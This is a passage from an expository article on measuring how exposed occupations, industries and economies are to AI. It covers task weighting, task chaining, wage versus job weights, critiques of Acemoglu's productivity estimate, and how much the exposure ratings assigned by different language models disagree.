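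Adding time weights changed 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of the most exposed. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, and the 11 that replaced them included economists, statisticians and computer programmers. Bookkeeping clerks dropped out even though their score rose from 0.757 to 0.803, because the score needed to make the list rose from 0.731 to 0.868.

Other results hardly changed. The 25 least exposed occupations and the general pattern of which skills go with exposure stayed the same. As with the versions of the AIOE, the choice of weights matters most for lists of the "most exposed jobs," which newspapers and policy reports tend to repeat.

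### When tasks depend on one another

A more basic problem is that an average treats tasks as independent, however they are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues noted that some tasks have to be finished before others can start. The building inspector has to visit the site before writing a report. Even if AI did all three exposed tasks instantly, the visits would take just as long, so the inspector could do at most two-thirds more visits in the same hours.

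Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study this problem with a model in which work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, which the researchers call a chain, with a person checking only the last one. If the AI fails anywhere in the chain, it has to start the chain again. The expected cost in human time is:

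$$\text{cost of a chain} = \frac{\text{time to check the last step}}{\text{probability that AI gets every step right}}$$

In one example, a job has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. Each easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Each hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time.

- If easy and hard steps alternate, AI is not worth using. Checking one easy step costs 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6 minutes, which is more than doing it by hand. The whole job takes 28 minutes.
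- If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both before anyone checks. This costs 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7), or about 12.2 minutes, instead of 16 by hand. The whole job takes about 24.2 minutes.

If half the steps in each of two jobs suit AI, a simple average gives both jobs the same score. But only the job where those steps are consecutive gains anything, because a hard step between two suitable ones stops AI from doing them as a chain.

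Chains can also make the average too low. In another of their examples, a hard step comes between two steps that AI does reliably. The fastest arrangement is to let AI do all three and check the result once, which takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if the person does the steps that are faster by hand. AI ends up doing the hard step, even though a person does that step better when it is taken alone.

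Averaging the ratings of a job's current tasks cannot capture some of the ways the job can change. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, argues that better automation can make the remaining labor more valuable, even when some step still requires a human. It also points out that firms can redesign the remaining work. For example, a radiologist's job combines classifying images with consulting physicians. If AI classified the images, a hospital could build the job around the consultations, but an exposure score would still rate the old mix of tasks.

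Time weights have a related problem, because AI changes them. If AI halved the time for the inspector's three exposed tasks, the week's work would shrink by a fifth and site visits would make up 75% of what was left. Recalculating beta with the new time shares would lower it from 0.30 to 0.19. The occupation would look less exposed because its workers had adopted AI, even though AI's abilities had not changed.

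### The case for the simple average

The objection from linked tasks applies mainly to predictions of productivity or employment. Exposure is narrower, and an average of task ratings summarizes it reasonably well. The average is also easy to check, since anyone can trace a score back to its tasks. O\*NET does not record the order in which workers do their tasks, so an index based on chains of tasks would need another set of estimates.

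Demirer and colleagues made such estimates for O\*NET occupations by having a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They took exposure from the 2023 human ratings and AI use from Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other in the sequence. But the share of an occupation's tasks that were exposed strongly predicted the share done with AI. An occupation with 10 percentage points more exposed tasks had about 4 to 5 points more tasks done with AI. They found no significant difference based on how scattered the exposed tasks were.

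The result was different for 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had documented the order of the steps. Processes whose exposed steps were more scattered had significantly less AI use, even with the same share of exposed steps. One weakness of these data is that the researchers had to match the steps to O\*NET tasks by similar wording, which left only 4% of steps labeled as done with AI. Still, the documented order is more reliable than one a language model guessed. Together, the results suggest that the simple average works tolerably for O\*NET's broad task lists and less well for detailed workflows.

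There is also a mathematical reason why weights often matter less than one might expect. If an occupation has $n$ tasks and the weights add up to 1, the difference between the weighted score and the equal-weighted score is:

$$S_{\text{weighted}} - S_{\text{equal}} = n \times \text{Cov}(w_i, s_i)$$

$\text{Cov}(w_i, s_i)$ is the covariance between weights and task scores, which is positive if exposed tasks tend to have larger weights and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. If weights and task scores are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and weighting doesn't change the occupation score, however unequal the weights are. The inspector's score falls so far because the task with the largest weight is the unexposed one. Massage therapists and actuaries are real examples of the same problem, in opposite directions.

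Researchers still use simple averages. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, score each detailed occupation by its share of exposed tasks, then take an equal-weighted mean of the occupations in each major group. The group means range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work. Different task weights are unlikely to reverse a gap that wide.

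## Turning occupation scores into industry shares

To compare industries, researchers take a second average, this time over occupations instead of tasks. They weight each occupation's score by its share of the industry's jobs or of its wage bill:

$$E_n = \sum_k \omega_{kn} \, S_k$$

- $E_n$ is the exposure of industry $n$.
- $S_k$ is the score of occupation $k$, which is the same in every industry.
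- $\omega_{kn}$ is the weight of occupation $k$ in industry $n$. The weights in each industry add up to 1.

In the United States, the weights come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a BLS survey of employers that estimates how many people each industry employs in each occupation and what they earn. Industries have codes in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), where more digits mean a narrower industry. The OEWS weights can also turn industry scores into occupation scores. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this after measuring how strongly firms' share prices move with an AI factor in the stock market and averaging the results by industry.

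### Weighting by jobs or by wages

Suppose an industry employs only building inspectors, who have a beta of 0.571, and groundskeepers, who have a score of 0.10.

| Occupation | Score | Share of jobs | Share of wages | Score × share of jobs | Score × share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: building inspectors | 0.571 | 30% | 50% | 0.171 | 0.286 |
| B: groundskeepers | 0.10 | 70% | 50% | 0.070 | 0.050 |
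| Industry | | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The two results differ because the inspectors are more exposed than the groundskeepers and earn 2.3 times as much. Wage weights raise an industry's score when its better-paid occupations are more exposed, which is the usual pattern in the 2023 ratings.

The job-weighted score measures how exposed the average employee's work is, which is useful to an agency planning training. The wage-weighted score measures how much of the payroll goes to exposed work, which matters more for estimating cost savings. Neither score is the share of workers who are exposed. In this industry, 30% of workers are in an occupation with a score above one half, and the other 70% are barely exposed.

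The choice between weighting by jobs and weighting by wages also matters for whole countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that white-collar workers hold 61% of jobs and earn 74% of wages in the US, compared with 14% of jobs and 30% of wages in India.

A wage-weighted score can be read as a share of payroll only if the occupation scores are time-weighted. With the inspector's time-weighted beta of 0.30, the industry's score falls from 0.34 to 0.20.

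Some questions need different weights. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) weights occupations by employment for its main estimates, then adds a factor for how relevant each occupation's work is to energy use.

### Results for industries and firms

In their 2021 paper *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans averaged their AIOE scores by industry to create the AI industry exposure index (AIIE). They also made a version for US counties. Most of the highest-scoring industries are in finance, insurance, accounting and law.

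The industry ranking is much steadier than the occupation ranking. When Felten and colleagues switched to the language-modeling version in 2023, 17 of the 20 most exposed industries stayed in the top 20, but only four of the 20 most exposed occupations did. Changes in occupation scores partly cancel out within an industry, and there are fewer industries than occupations, so the top 20 covers a larger share of them. The three newcomers were business support services, travel arrangement and junior colleges. Business support services include call centers, so the telemarketers' rise to first place probably explains that industry's appearance on the list.

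Eloundou and colleagues calculated job-weighted beta scores for three-digit NAICS industries. The human and GPT-4 ratings produced broadly the same ranking. Data processing, information services and hospitals scored high, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining scored lower. Hospitals appear in neither of the AIIE's top-twenty lists, but the two studies divide industries differently, so their rankings are not strictly comparable.

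They also compared exposure with each industry's productivity growth since 2012 and found little relationship. They were checking for a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which labor-intensive services such as education become relatively more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere. AI could make this worse if it mainly helped industries that were already improving quickly. The result is somewhat reassuring about where the potential gains lie, but it can't show where gains will occur.

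Industry averages hide differences between firms. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) replaced industry staffing with counts of each firm's employees by occupation from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Across 7,894 publicly traded US firms, the average firm had 17% of its tasks exposed to a language model alone, 47% if E2 tasks count half and 77% if they count in full. Firms with more technology workers scored higher. But the three measures differed more from each other than firms did on any one measure, so a firm's score depends more on the credit given to E2 tasks than on the firm's staffing.

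The E2 weight also affects averages for the whole economy. Mouchel and colleagues found that their calibrated index has a higher job-weighted mean than their benchmark when only E1 tasks count, but a lower one when E2 tasks are weighted at 0.25 or more.

### Acemoglu's estimate of productivity gains

The best-known use of wage-weighted exposure is a forecast by Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates how much AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain is the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on the affected tasks.

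| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the wage bill | 20% | GPT-4 ratings from the 2023 study; US wages for 2019–22 |
| Part that is profitable to do with AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Affected share of GDP | 4.6% | 0.20 × 0.23 |
| Labor cost saved on affected tasks | 27% | Average of two experiments, 40% and 14% |
| Labor's share of total cost | 0.535 | National accounts for 14 industries |
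| Total cost saved on affected tasks | 14.4% | 0.27 × 0.535 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 0.046 × 0.144 |

Acemoglu's first step uses the "automation" index from Eloundou and colleagues rather than alpha, beta or zeta. For this index, GPT-4 estimated how much of each task AI could affect, in steps of 25 percentage points. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if the estimate was above 50%, which left 4,089 of about 19,000 tasks. He averaged exposure across the tasks in each occupation, weighted the occupations by their wage bills, and treated the resulting 20% as a share of GDP.

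The 23% comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues that estimated which computer vision tasks would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. Acemoglu applied this figure to every exposed task, noting that "this is not an innocuous step" and that he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI.

Industries affect the calculation through the labor share. Acemoglu assigned the exposed tasks to 14 industries according to where each occupation's workers are employed, then averaged the industries' labor shares. Exposed work is concentrated in industries where labor makes up slightly less of the cost, so the result is 0.535, below the ordinary labor share of 0.576. With 0.576, the TFP gain would be 0.72%. The first draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives an upper bound of 0.71%.

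The main multiplication is correct, but the paper has a few small errors. A TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.066% a year, not 0.064%, and one passage gives the affected share of GDP as 0.046% instead of 4.6%. The 14% figure comes from a call center where AI helped staff resolve 14% more issues per hour, which means spending about 12% less time on each. Correcting this would lower the TFP gain only to 0.64%.

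Acemoglu then reduced the estimate because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success. He sorted the exposed tasks into easy and hard using their verbs, their work activities and a model trained on 500 hand-labeled examples. Verbs like "draft" and "transcribe" suggested an easy task, while "diagnose" and "advise" suggested a hard one. Easy tasks made up 72.6% of exposed work by wage bill. For hard tasks he assumed a labor saving of 7%, half the call center's figure, and this assumption reduces the total to 0.53%. He acknowledges that the 7% is a guess, but it has little effect on the total because hard tasks make up only 1.3% of GDP in his calculation.

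Estimating GDP growth from TFP growth also requires an assumption about investment. If investment grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by about 1.75 times as much as TFP, or 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade. If investment responds more strongly, the upper bound for GDP growth is about 1.4% to 1.56%.

### Replies to Acemoglu

Some replies keep the method but change the inputs. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic made in January 2026 from records of Claude use. Both cover almost the same share of the wage bill (18% to 20%), but Anthropic's starting estimate is 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, about 27 times Acemoglu's.

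Two differences explain most of the gap. Anthropic found that tasks went 9 to 12 times faster, saving about 90% of the time instead of 27%. It also dropped the 23% profitability filter, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is worth it. A 90% saving on 18% to 20% of the wage bill comes to 16% to 18% over ten years, close to Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points a year after it allowed for failed tasks and for bottlenecks elsewhere in the work.

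The experiments Acemoglu relies on date from 2022 and 2023, and one of them used GPT-3.5, so they probably understate what current models save. His profitability filter also fits language models poorly because it is based on computer vision systems, which a firm has to build and install, while an office worker can open a chatbot. Estimates from Claude conversations have no control group, and they probably overstate the typical saving because users choose which tasks to bring.

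Removing only the profitability filter from Acemoglu's calculation raises the gain from 0.66% to 2.9%. His own, much milder test raised the profitable share from 23% to 30%, which gives a gain of about 0.9%.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with its own estimates of exposure and cost savings. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A cutoff for whole jobs can give a very different share from an average over tasks. If the scores in the two-occupation example measured automation, this rule would count all of the inspectors' pay, which is half the payroll, and none of the groundskeepers' pay.

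Other critics object to what the method leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes its most important channels almost without discussion. He set aside improvements to tasks that machines already do, and AI's effect on scientific research, because he did not expect large advances of that kind within ten years. He discussed new tasks but left them out of the main estimate. Excluding research matters most, and it was easier to defend in 2024 than now, when AI does much more research work.

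Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain that an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth while people adopt it, and then growth returns to its old rate. Technologies that lead to many further inventions, or that improve research itself, can keep growth higher for longer. Multiplying exposed tasks by cost savings captures only the first kind of gain, because it starts from the tasks people do today.

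Acemoglu thought his estimate was probably too high, because firms were adopting AI slowly and would need time to reorganize around it. Better exposure scores alone cannot settle the debate between his critics and defenders, because the rival estimates differ least on the exposed share of wages, although Acemoglu's share is based on what AI could do and Anthropic's on what people use it for.

### The same occupation in different industries

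The industry formula gives an occupation the same score wherever its members work. A city's building inspector may spend most of the day on site, while an insurer's may review photographs at a desk. O\*NET combines workers from all industries into one set of task ratings, so both inspectors score 0.571. Two firms with the same job titles therefore get the same scores, even if they organize the work differently.

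Murugan and colleagues face the same problem across countries, since a shopkeeper's tasks in Burundi differ from those in Luxembourg. They suggest that these differences may matter less than those between occupations within the broad groups in their employment data. This is plausible, but they don't measure the differences within occupations.

### Converting between occupation codes

Before researchers can apply the weights, they have to match occupation codes, which often differ between the exposure scores and the employment data. For example, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that poets and writers have different exposure scores in the O\*NET data but share one six-digit code in the OEWS. Researchers have to combine the two scores without knowing how many poets there are, and a plain average gives a small specialty as much influence as a large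 one.

Revisions to the occupation codes cause a similar problem. The AIOE uses the 2010 version of the Standard Occupational Classification, which separates applications developers (language-modeling score of 0.882) from systems software developers (1.166). The 2018 version combines them. Their simple average is 1.024, but the average should be weighted by how many people did each job. When a revision splits an occupation instead, all the new occupations get the old score, even if their work differs.

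Matching rules also determine which occupations stay in a study. Felten and colleagues matched their scores to 2021 wage data first by code and then by title, and found 708 occupations in both data sets, down from 774 in the original index. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and exposure, used O\*NET's official table for converting 2010 codes to 2018 codes, matched identical codes directly only where the table gave no score, and ended with 754 occupations in its main estimates. Dropping small occupations has little effect on a national average, but it could noticeably change the score of an industry that employs many of their workers.

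International comparisons need broader occupation groups. Murugan and colleagues used the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which has 436 detailed occupations, but comparable employment data were available for only 40 broad groups in 141 countries. General practitioners, for example, are grouped with other health professionals.

To avoid relying on American task lists, they used exposure scores from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Its researchers started from 29,753 tasks in Polish occupational data, collected judgments on 2,861 of them from 1,640 workers, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to predict the rest. Using these scores therefore assumes that jobs everywhere resemble Polish jobs rather than American ones.

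National exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The white-collar share of employment explains 91% of the variation between countries, so the index adds little to a simple count of office workers and professionals. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of Burundi's score, so an error in that group's score would shift the country's figure almost in proportion.

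### When staffing changes but the ratings do not

An industry's score can change even though nobody has rated a task again. The change has two parts:

$$\Delta E_n = \sum_k \Delta \omega_{kn} \, S_k + \sum_k \omega'_{kn} \, \Delta S_k$$

The first sum is the effect of staffing changes at the old scores, and the second is the effect of score changes at the new staffing, $\omega'_{kn}$. If inspectors fell from 30% to 20% of jobs in the two-occupation industry, its job-weighted score would fall from 0.24 to 0.19, and the whole drop would come from the first sum. If AI had caused the job losses, the industry would look less exposed because of AI's own effect on staffing. Wage-weighted scores can also change when one occupation gets a raise, even if staffing stays the same.

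Researchers can avoid this by keeping the weights from a base year, but those weights then describe an increasingly outdated workforce. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, needed weights that change with the market because they were studying job openings. Official US figures give openings by industry but not by occupation, so they divided each industry's openings among occupations according to its online job postings that month. The mix of occupations in job postings can differ from the mix firms employ, especially when some occupations have high turnover.

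The 2026 study of energy use tested how much its sector scores depend on particular occupations. It drew occupations at random from each sector 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the job-weighted average each time. The range that contains 95% of the results, called the "composition-sensitivity interval", is wide if a few occupations largely determine the score. The interval does not cover errors in the ratings, so a sector's score can be wrong even if its interval is narrow.

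## How far the ratings depend on who does the rating

Occupation and industry averages treat each task's class as given. In most recent indices, a language model assigned that class, and researchers who used a different model with the same tasks and rubric got very different scores.

### One rubric, four models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models rate the same O\*NET tasks using the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between the highest and lowest sets of ratings, and agreement between raters fell as low as 57%. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, the newer models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and the researchers compared them with the original GPT-4.

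The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports ratings for 705 occupations. Gemini gave the lowest ratings and Claude the highest, while ChatGPT-5 rated tasks about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, ChatGPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%.

Published summaries disagree about what the extremes measure. Northwestern University gives 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, and 3% to 51% as the share of occupations at high risk. Yin's own article, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure." The 14% to 51% range most likely refers to the average job's tasks, because the working paper reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6.

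A gap that wide limits how often the models can agree. If one model calls 14% of tasks exposed and another calls 51% exposed, they must differ on at least 37% of tasks and can agree on at most 63%. Labels assigned at random at those rates would match 49% of the time. If the 57% agreement comes from this pair of models and a yes-or-no label, the models did only a little better than chance, and most of their disagreement was about how many tasks are exposed.

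Progress in AI may explain part of the rise from GPT-4 to ChatGPT-5. It can't explain the widest gap, which is between Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, because both models came out in 2025.

### Supervisors and mixed jobs

The models disagreed mostly about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work, according to Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Claude rated occupations from chief executives to factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The models also gave very different scores to accountants and to advertising managers.

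Under the rubric, tasks that involve heavy human interaction are rated E0, but a supervisor also writes schedules, instructions and performance reviews, which a language model can draft. The rater has to guess which part takes longer. Raters face the same problem when one task statement for building inspectors covers both examining a structure and recording the result.

Yin and her colleagues think the disagreement may reflect real uncertainty about what "exposure" means. Two models can follow the same rubric but rate a supervisor's work on different abilities, one on whether AI could plan the week and the other on whether it could calm an angry employee.

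### The same regressions with different scores

Yin and colleagues then used each set of scores in the same difference-in-differences analysis, which compared how employment changed over time in more and less exposed groups. In the regressions on individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. In the regressions on counties, the estimate ranged from significant and negative to insignificant and positive.

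The Financial Times attributes the negative estimate to the original GPT-4 scores and the positive one to Gemini's. Yin's article describes the positive estimate as predicting employment gains, which is too strong because the estimate is statistically insignificant and therefore compatible with no effect. The county result shows that the evidence for job losses depends on the rater, but it gives no good evidence that exposure raises employment.

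### Why the errors do not cancel out

If a rater's errors were random, they would usually make a real effect look smaller, but a researcher with many occupations could still trust its direction. Errors that depend on the kind of job are worse, because employment in that kind of job may be changing for other reasons.

Suppose an economy has equal numbers of manual workers, clerks and supervisors, and AI reduces employment by 1 percentage point for every 0.1 of true exposure. Separately, the reopening of restaurants after a pandemic raises employment among supervisors by 8 points. Two raters score the exposure of manual workers and clerks correctly, but one scores supervisors too low and the other scores them too high.

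| Group | Employment change | True exposure | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | −1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supervisors | +4% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clerks | −7% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Estimated effect of 0.1 more exposure, in percentage points | | −1.0 | −1.4 | +0.25 |

The estimates in the last row come from fitting a straight line through the three groups. With the true scores, the reopening doesn't distort the line, because supervisors, the growing group, are exactly in the middle of the exposure range. Rater A places supervisors at the bottom, which makes exposure look more harmful than it is, and Rater B places them at the top, which makes it look slightly beneficial. The raters agree on the other two groups, and the employment data are the same in both cases.

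A simpler error is to get the scale wrong. A rater who doubled every score would halve the estimated effect but keep the occupations in the right order, so a researcher could remove the problem by using ranks instead of scores. Differences in scale may account for some of the 2.4-fold variation that Yin and colleagues found. Ranks would not help with raters A and B, whose errors change the order.

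A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that greater accuracy doesn't prevent this. Three artificial annotators labeled the outcomes of an imaginary drug trial in which the true effect was 1.0. The annotator with random errors was the least accurate and produced an estimate of about 0.62. The other two made fewer errors, but their errors depended on which patients had received the drug. One made the drug look safer than it was, and the other pushed the estimate up to 1.43. The exposure studies usually use ratings to explain an outcome, whereas the labels in the simulation were the outcome, but the same principle applies. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), if a model's errors are correlated with the other variables in a regression, collecting more data won't correct the estimate, even if the average error is tiny.

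### Rankings are steadier than levels

The largest test of model raters is a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models from three companies rated 44 general work activities in each of 25 broad occupation groups, or 1,100 combinations. The rubric required a time saving of 25% instead of 50%, and the models gave a probability for each class instead of choosing one. The researchers weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was to their own job.

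They also changed one part of the process at a time and measured how consistently it ranked the 1,100 combinations. A value of 1 means the ranking stayed the same.

| What changed | Consistency of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed only (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Random seed only (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
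| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |
| Company | 0.756 |

Running the same model again changes its ratings little, so a study that reports high consistency between runs has tested the smallest source of variation. Two versions of Google's model differed about as much as models from different companies. A researcher who uses only the newest model from each company would therefore miss part of the disagreement between models.

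The nine models' ratings ranked jobs by exposure in a fairly similar order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the levels of exposure differed. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The share varies much more than the mean because many jobs score close to 0.5, so a modest shift in a model's ratings moves many of them across the cutoff.

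*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found the same pattern with a different rubric, for how well AI could learn a task by reinforcement learning. Three models' ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and about 0.97 across occupations. One model's average rating was still higher, at 33.1 compared with 29.0 and 29.3 for the other two.

These results are hard to reconcile with Northwestern University's report that the rankings in Yin's study barely correlate. Agreement is easier on the British activities because they range from writing long documents to physical stamina, which almost any rater would put at opposite ends. The measure of exposure may also matter. Mouchel and colleagues compared their index, built from the ratings of seven models, with GPT-4's 2023 ratings. The rank correlation across occupations was 0.92 when E2 tasks counted for half, but only 0.54 when only E1 tasks counted.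 If Yin's scores cover direct exposure, as the phrase in her article suggests, one would expect weak correlations. People and GPT-4 also disagreed most about E1 in 2023.

### What human raters know

Using human raters avoids the circularity that Yin and her colleagues object to, in which the technology under study is also used to measure its own reach. But few people know enough about both the job and the technology to rate well. A payroll clerk knows how much of the job is chasing missing timesheets and correcting other people's mistakes, but may never have seen a current model read scanned forms. An AI researcher knows what the model can do with the forms but nothing about the rest of the clerk's work. The annotators in the 2023 study mostly had the researcher's kind of knowledge, and the crowd workers who rated machine learning in 2018 may have lacked both kinds.

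To produce an informed rating, the clerk and the researcher would need to exchange what they know before rating. Averaging their separate ratings is not enough. If the clerk underestimates the tool and the researcher overlooks half the work, their errors may partly cancel, but only by luck. The International Labour Organization's index goes some way toward such an exchange by having experts review workers' answers.

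Human raters also disagree with one another, and most on the tasks that matter here. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how subject experts, trained non-experts, crowd workers and language models code texts for social science. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models coded the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models coded differently. If exposure ratings follow the same pattern, a panel of experts would agree on the easy tasks and split on the supervisory ones, leaving no reliable answer to check the models against.

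*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) published expert and model scores side by side. GLM and InternLM are Chinese language models.

| Occupation group | Human experts | GLM | GPT-4 | InternLM | Mean of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific researchers | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Engineers and technicians | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
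| Agricultural technicians | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Aircraft and marine technicians | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

In this sample, GLM gave all four groups nearly the same high score. For aircraft and marine technicians, whose work is both mental and physical, the models' mean of 0.28 is fairly close to the experts' 0.37, although no single model's score is. One model's score is far above the experts' and two are far below, so the differences partly cancel in the mean.

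People can still supply knowledge that the models' ratings lack. Gao and Huang (2026) had a group of language models score O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities for technical feasibility and business risk, then used the variance in the scores to guide an expert panel's review. They concluded that the models' probabilities alone did not capture institutional obstacles to adoption. Sending experts only the items the models disagree on saves them time, but it leaves out any item that every model gets wrong in the same way.

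### Disagreement between whole indices

Indices built by different methods differ more than ratings from models using the same rubric, partly because the indices measure different things. Henseke and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of their index with several older ones.

| Compared with the British index | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's automation probability (2017) | −0.58 |
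| Webb's exposure to robots | −0.47 |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 0.21 |
| 2023 exposure ratings, GPT-4 | 0.753 |
| 2023 exposure ratings, human | 0.758 |

The negative correlations are expected, because robots and earlier software mostly affected routine and manual work, while language models affect reading and writing. An index that agreed with measures of both would be suspect. The ILO research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes the same reversal, with earlier measures pointing to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs and newer ones to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

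Webb's patent index is harder to interpret, since it is also meant to measure exposure to AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined five sources into a corrected exposure score, using a statistical model of each rater's mistakes. The GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 scores each had a correlation of 0.96 with the corrected score, and Webb's had 0.07. But four of the five sources were language models, and a score based on what the sources have in common will be closer to the majority. The result shows that Webb's index measures something different from the language models' scores, but it doesn't show whether the models are right.

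Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O\*NET tasks on traits such as tacit knowledge and the amount of data available to train AI. Management, science and engineering came out most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction least. The 2023 ranking is similar, although it used different criteria. Any index that separates office work from manual work will reproduce most of this order, so the similarity is weak evidence that either index can correctly rank two office jobs, such as accountant and advertising manager.

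### Several raters, open models and published prompts

Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using model-generated scores report its results under several models. Henseke and colleagues did this with nine models. They compared occupations a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, and found that pay in the more exposed ones fell by about 2% relative to the others after 2022. The estimate was between 1.8% and 2.2% whichever model's scores they used, so the choice of model doesn't explain the decline. It had begun before ChatGPT, though, so AI may not be the cause.

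Their result for job advertisements was much more fragile. With any of the nine models' ratings, exposed occupations had fewer new postings after 2022. After the researchers controlled for how easily each occupation can be done from home, the estimate was positive and significant with seven models' ratings and slightly negative with the other two. A study using only GPT-4o would have found almost no association, while one using another model could have reported a precise positive effect. Exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so controlling for one leaves only about a third of the variation in the other, and the raters' disagreements make up a larger share of what remains.

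Publishing the prompt matters as much as naming the model. Mouchel and colleagues print their prompt in full, and they ran the same seven models with a shorter and a longer version. The longer version added news and research passages, O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions, and an instruction to divide each task into parts and rate it by the part that takes the most time. It lowered the mean task score from 0.465 to 0.311 and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. The number of exposed workers therefore depended heavily on instructions that most readers of an index never see. The longer prompt's task rankings did not match records of Claude use any better than the shorter prompt's did.

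Companies change and retire the models they offer online, so Mouchel and colleagues used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Other researchers can therefore repeat the ratings exactly. But the seven models are much smaller than the leading systems whose abilities they rate, which may make their ratings too low. Three of them also descend from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the seven sets of ratings are not independent. Under a single prompt, the models' mean scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369.

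Another remedy is to weight the models by how well their ratings match actual AI use. Mouchel and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's usage records, and just over half the weight went to Qwen3, the model that gave the lowest ratings. Most tasks in those records have a score of zero, so the procedure favors whichever model rates tasks "not exposed" most often. The weighting also shifted measured exposure toward better-paid occupations, where more of Claude's users work. Mouchel and colleagues advise researchers who want to describe AI's capability to use the version without this weighting. Results also depend on which AI platform the usage data come from. Northwestern University reports that Yin and Burhan Ogut found, in a companion paper, that this choice can shift employment estimates by 42% to 93%.

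### What averaging cannot fix

The most common remedy is averaging ratings from several models, which reduces some errors. In the three-group example, averaging raters A and B gives supervisors a score of 0.5 instead of the true 0.4. The estimated effect becomes −0.68 for each 0.1 of exposure, which has the right sign but is about a third too small. The estimate comes this close only because the two raters erred in opposite directions.

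Henseke and colleagues divide a model's rating into four parts:

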